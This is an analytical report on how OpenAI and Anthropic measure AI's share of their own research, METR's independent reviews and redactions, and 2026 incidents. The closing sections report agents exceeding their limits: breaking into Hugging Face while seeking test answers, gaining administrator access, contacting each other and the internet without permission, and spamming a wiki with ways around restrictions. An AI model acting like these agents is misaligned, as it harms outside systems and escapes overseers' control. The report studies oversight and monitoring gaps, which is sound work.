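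This figure measures agent activity. If a researcher's agent starts ten subagents and each runs for an hour, they add ten hours, or 1.25 workdays, to the total, even if none of them finds anything useful. A new version of the software that splits tasks among more subagents could raise the figure without making the research any faster. The figure is still useful for tracking the trend. OpenAI's researchers went from less than one agent-workday per human workday before June 2026 to more than three within a few months.

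OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day at API prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600, which is more than the $9,567.53 per employee that Ramp found at the typical firm among the top 1% of its paying customers. The comparison is loose because Ramp divides spending among all employees and OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own models. The post also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. The gap between $600 and $7,000 suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of the 3.1.

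OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the agents' output, measured in tokens, by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though. An agent may produce 50,000 tokens while writing and debugging an experiment, but it can recommend which experiment to run next in one sentence. AI could therefore influence planning considerably even if planning accounts for very few tokens. OpenAI states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. The token counts are consistent with that statement but don't establish it.

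Some of the best evidence in the post is less direct. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for getting technical support from other teams, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has ended its sessions so it can work on other improvements. Nobody collected these records to show how useful AI is, so they are less open to exaggeration than a poll.

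OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need even more help with the multi-day tasks in its definition of a research intern. The success rates also exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could include many unnoticed failures.

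OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its data. It calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, which allows more experiments with or without agents. The figures on agent use also leave out some of the tools researchers use.

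OpenAI has since repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay for business customers, which argues that better models expand what customers can afford to do. A high number is good advertising for a company that sells coding agents. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it may help explain why OpenAI publishes how long its agents run rather than, for example, how much of their work researchers throw away.

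### Anthropic's automation index

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a different set of figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic calls the first of these measurements its R&D Automation Index. It produced the index in four steps, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report:

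1. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people at the company carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude grader assigned automation levels on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

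In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none had reached level 5.

"Leads" refers to level 4. For example, a researcher might want to know why a new model does badly on a math test. At level 3, she decides which possible causes to examine, has Claude run each check, and puts the results together herself. At level 4, she asks Claude to find the cause, and it plans and runs the checks and gives her an explanation, which she questions and then accepts or rejects. At both levels a person chooses the problem and approves the answer, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research unsupervised. The figure also doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead a task that a person would have finished sooner.

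Anthropic compiled its list of tasks from written records, which may have raised its figure for AI's share of the work. Agents leave detailed logs, while a conversation in a corridor or an idea on the way home leaves no record. Chan and colleagues mention the same difficulty with software that tracks how researchers spend their time. If the unrecorded work is mostly human, Anthropic's list overstates AI's share.

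Both companies used Epoch AI's proposal, but comparing the 3.1 agent-workdays with the 26% doesn't show which company has automated more of its research. OpenAI used the six categories to sort what its agents produced, while Anthropic applied the automation levels to its own, much longer list of tasks.

### What agreement between raters proves

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of a sample of its staff. Claude and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task chose the same level 35% of the time.

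Claude therefore agreed with staff more often than staff agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean it knew more than they did. Suppose three employees rate a task 2, 3 and 4, so no two of them agree. If Claude answers 3, it matches one of them exactly and is within one level of all three. A rater that avoids extremes will do well on both measures.

The 97% also sounds more impressive than it is, because most of the work was at the same level. Imagine two raters who ignore the tasks and assign levels at random, in proportions close to Anthropic's results: 65% at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 9% at level 2. They would be more than one level apart only when one of them chose 2 and the other chose 4:

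- exact agreement = 0.65² + 0.26² + 0.09² ≈ 50%
- agreement within one level = 1 − 2 × 0.26 × 0.09 ≈ 95%

Anthropic's employees must have spread their ratings more widely than in the example, or they would have agreed with each other more than 35% of the time. Chance would therefore produce less agreement between them and Claude, but the three percentages aren't enough to calculate how much less. A statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would show how much they agree beyond what chance would produce.

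The 97% agreement makes it unlikely that Claude often misreads the scale badly, for instance by rating a task 4 when staff think AI barely helps with it. But the ratings could still be wrong if Claude and the staff make the same mistake, such as remembering the tasks that went well and forgetting the ones someone had to redo.

Agreement within one level also does little to support the headline figure, which depends entirely on the line between level 3 and level 4. If one in ten of the tasks rated level 3 really belonged at level 4, Claude's share would be 32.5% instead of 26%. If one in four of the tasks rated level 4 belonged at level 3, it would be 19.5%. In both cases, every rating would still be within one level of the correct one. Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise from less than 1% to 26%, if Claude applied the scale in the same way to both months. But many tasks may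 have been just short of level 4 in February, in which case a modest improvement in the models could have raised them all to level 4 at around the same time.

### Oversight and computing power

Anthropic's second measurement covers the automatic systems that monitor its agents. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it assessed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system looks at what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

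A low blocking rate could mean the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses it when they do. To tell which, Anthropic would have to plant known sabotage attempts and publish how many the monitor catches. Chan and colleagues propose a test of this kind.

For the third measurement, Anthropic calculated how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from July 13 to 20, 2026. In such a short period, the start or end of one large training run could change the shares considerably. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share doesn't directly reflect how much effort the company puts into it. A team of 50 people studying a finished model may use less computing power in a month than one training run uses in a day.

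Still, this is probably the easiest of the three measurements for outsiders to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips and electricity leave physical traces and invoices, while assigning an automation level requires judgment. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor figures such as these.

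Both companies reported quickly. OpenAI published its mid-August figures about three weeks later, and Anthropic published its August results about two and a half weeks after the month ended.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other frontier developers publish much less. On an earnings call in early 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. That figure covers the whole company, including engineers working on search, maps and advertising, so it is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to research at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

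According to Chan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework treats machine learning research as one of the areas in which a model could become dangerously capable, and recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have set similar thresholds. A model reaches Anthropic's if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Outsiders can learn from these thresholds when a company intends to take extra precautions, but not how much of its research AI does today.

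Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to have published nothing comparable to either September report. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI in early 2026, so at least some such information exists. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at xAI or the Chinese companies has tried to measure internal use.

The public figures on AI research automation cover two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not be typical. A developer whose researchers use AI heavily has more reason to publish such figures, since they can help attract customers and employees. Chan and colleagues similarly say that companies tend to share strong test results and may leave out weak ones.

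### The fourteen proposed measures

Chan and colleagues published their 14 proposed measures in March 2026, six months before the OpenAI and Anthropic reports. They judged how easy each measure would be to collect and how sensitive the information is. The table compares their proposals with what has since become public, mainly from the two companies.

| Measure | Status | What is public | Sensitivity |
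|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's performance on research tasks | Public | Benchmark results from developers and outside testers | Low |
| 2. AI compared with people and with human–AI teams | Partly public | Comparisons with people on a few tasks | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Partly public | Related experiments, which may not resemble real research | Low to moderate |
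| 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | Public | Results in the reports that accompany new models | Low to moderate |
| 5. Improvements in computing efficiency | Partly public | Outside estimates based on public data | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views on AI and productivity | Partly public | Anthropic's polls, and anecdotes from OpenAI | Low |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Missing | General statements that people decide | High |
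| 8. How researchers spend their time | Missing | Nothing systematic | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Missing | No defect rates | Moderate to high |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partly public | Anthropic's figures on blocked actions, and some incident reports | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Partly public | Rough headcounts from sources such as LinkedIn | Moderate to high |
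| 12. How companies divide their computing power | Partly public | One week at Anthropic, and some changes at OpenAI | High |
| 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Missing | OpenAI's use of agents at API prices, which isn't a cost | Moderate |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Missing | No list of permissions | Moderate to high |

Tests of the models are the most widely available, partly because outsiders can run them on any model on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR ran such tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tests only measure what a model can do in an artificial setting, and a developer might use a capable model cautiously or trust a weaker one too much.

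The companies have published little on several of the entries marked as partly public. For the staff survey, Anthropic has its poll of 130 employees and an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, whom it reached through internal channels and direct outreach. Chan and colleagues want companies to repeat such surveys regularly and compare teams, because that could show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as work on making models more capable. Neither company's headline figures separate the two. If Claude led 40% of the work on training new models and 10% of the work on making them safe, the index could still be 26%.

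The figures on blocked actions are also only a partial substitute for a count of subversion attempts. The monitor might flag an agent that tries to delete the wrong folder because it misunderstood an instruction, but miss one that subtly falsifies a result. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what the AI attempted, how they detected it, how serious it was, and whether it looked deliberate.

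Another reason headcount is hard to interpret is that it may not fall when a company automates research. Chan and colleagues, drawing on Toner and colleagues, note that the number of researchers could stay high or even grow as long as people do the work that AI can't. A researcher who directs 20 agents is worth more to a company than one who directs none, so the company may want to hire more researchers.

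Apart from the share of spending, the five missing measures are about how people and AI divide authority over the work: which decisions AI influences, how much time people spend checking it, how often its errors get past them, and what it may do without asking. Anthropic's June essay reports that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Anthropic describes those bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code, so the finding is about Claude checking people's work and doesn't show how well people check Claude's.

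Outsiders can see from the published figures that AI is doing more work, but not whether the checking has kept up. This gap matters more as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, which puts pressure on reviewers to work faster or check less.

### Why companies might report some figures only in confidence

Chan and colleagues consider four measures suitable for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, the division of computing power, attempts to subvert research, and computing costs as a share of research spending. Information about decisions could expose a company's strategy. Details of a subversion attempt could help attackers find weaknesses in its systems. Competitors could use figures on computing power to learn how much a company has and what it is prioritizing.

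Even a few percentages can reveal more than they seem to. After August 7, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, the computing power that one group of training workloads used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying amounts, but these percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much as the Astra class:

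0.85 × 0.592 ÷ 0.172 ≈ 2.9

A competitor can therefore work out that about a quarter of this computing power went to Astra-class models. This leak was probably harmless, but it helps explain why companies hesitate to publish regular breakdowns.

There may also be a safety reason for secrecy. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast, but it also lets a company protect its commercial secrets in the name of safety. Readers of a redacted report can't tell which motive applied to which passage.

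The companies have less reason to keep some of the other missing information secret. Chan and colleagues rate data on how researchers spend their time as only low to moderate in sensitivity, provided that the categories are broad. They rate the share of research spending that goes to computing as moderately sensitive and say that working it out takes only simple accounting. A high-level summary of what AI may do without approval, such as whether it can change production code on its own, would reveal much less than a full list of permissions.

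Companies have also published information that looked too sensitive to release. Chan and colleagues put the division of computing power in their most sensitive group, but six months later Anthropic released a week of data on how it divides its own. In November 2026, OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data, and presents Anthropic's release as reciprocating OpenAI's. The curves show how fast the models are improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI's own work rather than from researchers or additional computing power.

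## How independent evaluators checked Anthropic's account

METR has twice checked Anthropic's account of how much of its research is done by AI. In May 2026, it published a review of an argument in one of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In November, after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR published its own estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving.

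### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so the company uses it as an early indicator for other fields.
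2. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. The risk that it will automate dangerous research in any field is therefore very low.

Anthropic had trouble supporting the second step with tests, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most tests of autonomous work for them to still show its limits. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%.

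If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely, but 40% is far above a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the wording might encourage low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

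Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, which could only make the result more reassuring. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and Anthropic didn't ask them to reconsider.

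METR also objected to the argument itself. It thought the first step was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how well AI does in different sciences. It pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only set the overall direction, Anthropic could truthfully deny full automation even as progress became much faster.

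METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. A model has no record of public use when it is first released, and never will if it is only used inside the company.

Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one of the text with the expected corrections. In the corrected text, Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Neither change affects METR's main objections.

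### How well people judge their own speed

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of an experiment it ran with experienced open-source developers in 2025. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR chose at random which tasks the developers could use AI on. Random choice matters because developers otherwise tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it, and nobody can observe how long those tasks would have taken without it.

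In a trial that METR researcher Thomas Kwa recalls in a note on Anthropic's productivity, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa (2026)). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 120 with it, while the developer believed it had taken about 80. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current models. Developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, although Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

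METR's later data showed developers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Such trials are the most reliable way to measure the speedup, but Kwa says developers' preference for using AI has since prevented METR from running one.

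Surveys are easier to run. Participants in a METR survey estimated their own gain from AI at about twofold, according to Kwa. In its May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately how fast people worked and how valuable their output was, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### From more code to faster research

Even a perfect measure of how much faster people write code wouldn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. AI then makes the coding eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 5.6 days, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast:

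10 ÷ (5 + 5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

If coding took no time at all, the project would still take five days, so she could never work more than twice as fast.

The eightfold increase that Anthropic reported, in code merged per person per day compared with 2021 to 2024, is a different quantity. The researcher in the example finishes 1.8 times as many projects and writes only 1.8 times as much code. To write eight times as much, she must also write more code per project, perhaps for extra checks and tools that weren't worth the effort before. Kwa uses a standard economic model in which additional code is useful, but less and less so. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive:

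8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Kwa then allows for AI helping less with the most important code, which lowers the gain to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, although he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

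Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't add any by working faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates how much research speeds up overall by raising the gain in labor to the power of 0.55. The table uses this formula and assumes computing power stays constant.

| Basis | Gain in researchers' work | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the work becomes 8 times faster | 1.8× | 1.4× |
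| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Eight times as much code, simple model | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Median in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll | 4× | 2.1× |

By this formula, the staff's estimate implies research was going slightly more than twice as fast. But in April, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. Either the employees overestimated their gain or research depends less on their work than the formula assumes. Greenblatt considered the fourfold gain very unlikely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains that a true fourfold gain would be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings.

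### The August 2026 risk report

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models, according to Benzinga (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

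The factor of two matters because it is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches the threshold when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes these conditions and notes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" them.

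METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

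The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But a reader who saw "not yet" in August could hardly have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. The public learned this only because an outside evaluator had both versions.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The second review was much more extensive. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on headcount, AI use, training and the benchmark scores of internal models. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied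 free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

METR described this access as unprecedented, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended heavily on records that Anthropic had produced.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", meaning those that software or a language model can grade, such as fixing a program until it passes a set of tests. It doesn't cover tasks like deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much.

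The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of how to analyze the scores. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

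The scores might also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart make this explanation hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew the chart found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a jump that came from training an unusually large model could be temporary, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests, while a higher rate would keep adding to the models' lead over the old trend.

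METR's staff disagreed somewhat, but most of those who worked on the assessment settled on a factor of about two. Their conclusion doesn't depend on AECI alone, since they found much of the unpublished evidence more informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so its researchers are less likely to have just confirmed what they already believed.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

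METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. If models are improving at twice the old rate and AI explains 80% of the increase, they would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

One of these factors may be a change in training methods. In mid-to-late 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and its models began to improve about twice as fast. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its author has kept updating, asks whether Anthropic got the same boost a year later. This account fits METR's view of late 2025, but METR thinks AI has since become the main cause. According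 to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether they rule out the training explanation.

METR was able to "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, as the cause. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas before they put them into a model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument is that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, labor would then account for about 55% of the combined effect. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives a direct contribution from AI of about 44%:

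0.55 × 80% = 44%

The one week of data Anthropic has published on its computing power can't confirm whether this happened. Even if it did, AI would still be the reason for buying the extra computing power, so whether the share is 44% or 80% depends partly on what counts as caused by AI.

If AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, its effect on researchers would have to be much larger than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, estimates the size of the effect in three steps:

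1. Models improve because of better methods and more training compute. If training compute doesn't grow any faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times.
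3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace requires a gain of perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR's 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat the staff's impressions as independent confirmation. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 was for the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding, so newer models and help with other tasks could explain some of the difference. The required gain would also be much smaller if the acceleration was 1.4 instead of 2, or if AI caused only half of it.

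METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that a doubling counts against the view that limited computing power would keep AI from speeding up research much, but thinks the limit could still take effect later. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

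### What Anthropic withheld

For the first review, Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication. It did neither, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although METR found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Mowshowitz, the withheld material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore learn roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether they would draw the same conclusion from it.

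The redaction is a serious loss, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other researchers could have tested METR's reading of it, as readers did when they replotted the AECI scores within days.

The redactions also make it harder to rule out bias. METR doesn't accept payment, but it needs companies' cooperation for this kind of work. Anthropic invited the review as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could appeal to investors even if it worried other people. None of this shows that either organization distorted the result, and METR's disclosure of the redactions counts in its favor.

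Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026). White said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic declined to give the committee the full report.

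The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence from competitors is much less persuasive when applied to legislators who agree not to publish it. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it showed the evidence to METR.

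## What incidents and leaks revealed about AI used inside developers

METR saw Anthropic's internal data on terms Anthropic had agreed to. A developer has less control over what becomes public when its AI disturbs someone else's computers or its employees talk to a journalist. Both happened in 2026, and outsiders learned of models and tests they probably would not have heard about otherwise.

### The Hugging Face incident

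On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week" and says the company didn't know whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them on very difficult cybersecurity tasks, and they were looking for the answers.

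The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. The next day, the two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

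OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, another alert led on-call staff to similar activity, but they advised that the test could continue. An outage on July 4 prompted repairs, but the leaders handling the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on July 7. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

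Outsiders had never heard of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon get it. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Only a small number of employees used it. A second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Both models fit even the narrow definition of internal deployment, and OpenAI would have had little reason to mention either without the break-in.

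Neither company's first statement gave the date of the attack. Three days after OpenAI came forward, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing pressure on the company. The full timeline followed on August 26, along with a separate investigation of the models' behavior by METR and Redwood Research.

### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI stopped all work with the prototype on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, also reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Other research continued or gradually resumed under stricter controls.

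The post attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused because of the incident alone. They probably couldn't have detected the pause either. OpenAI said how long the pause lasted but not when it happened or how large the postponed run was.

In the post, OpenAI gives more detail about monitoring, estimating that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. That expense gives a developer a financial reason to leave some internal uses unmonitored, so it would help to know which ones each company leaves out.

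### The German wiki

OpenAI was less open about an earlier incident. In May and June, its agents used DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit, to share answers and ways around their restrictions. tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. According to Business Today (2026), the site's moderator identified the posts as spam on June 2 and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting them.

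The public found out on September 4, when the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet. Within days the group had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without authorization (Fortune, 2026).

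On July 28, OpenAI had said that it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That may have been accurate, since filling a wiki with messages is less serious than stealing credentials. But readers could not tell from the statement that OpenAI's agents had been writing to the public internet for weeks before the attack.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

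After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR to review, Anthropic found records that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January, so preparing for the outside review helped Anthropic detect a case before METR had read anything.

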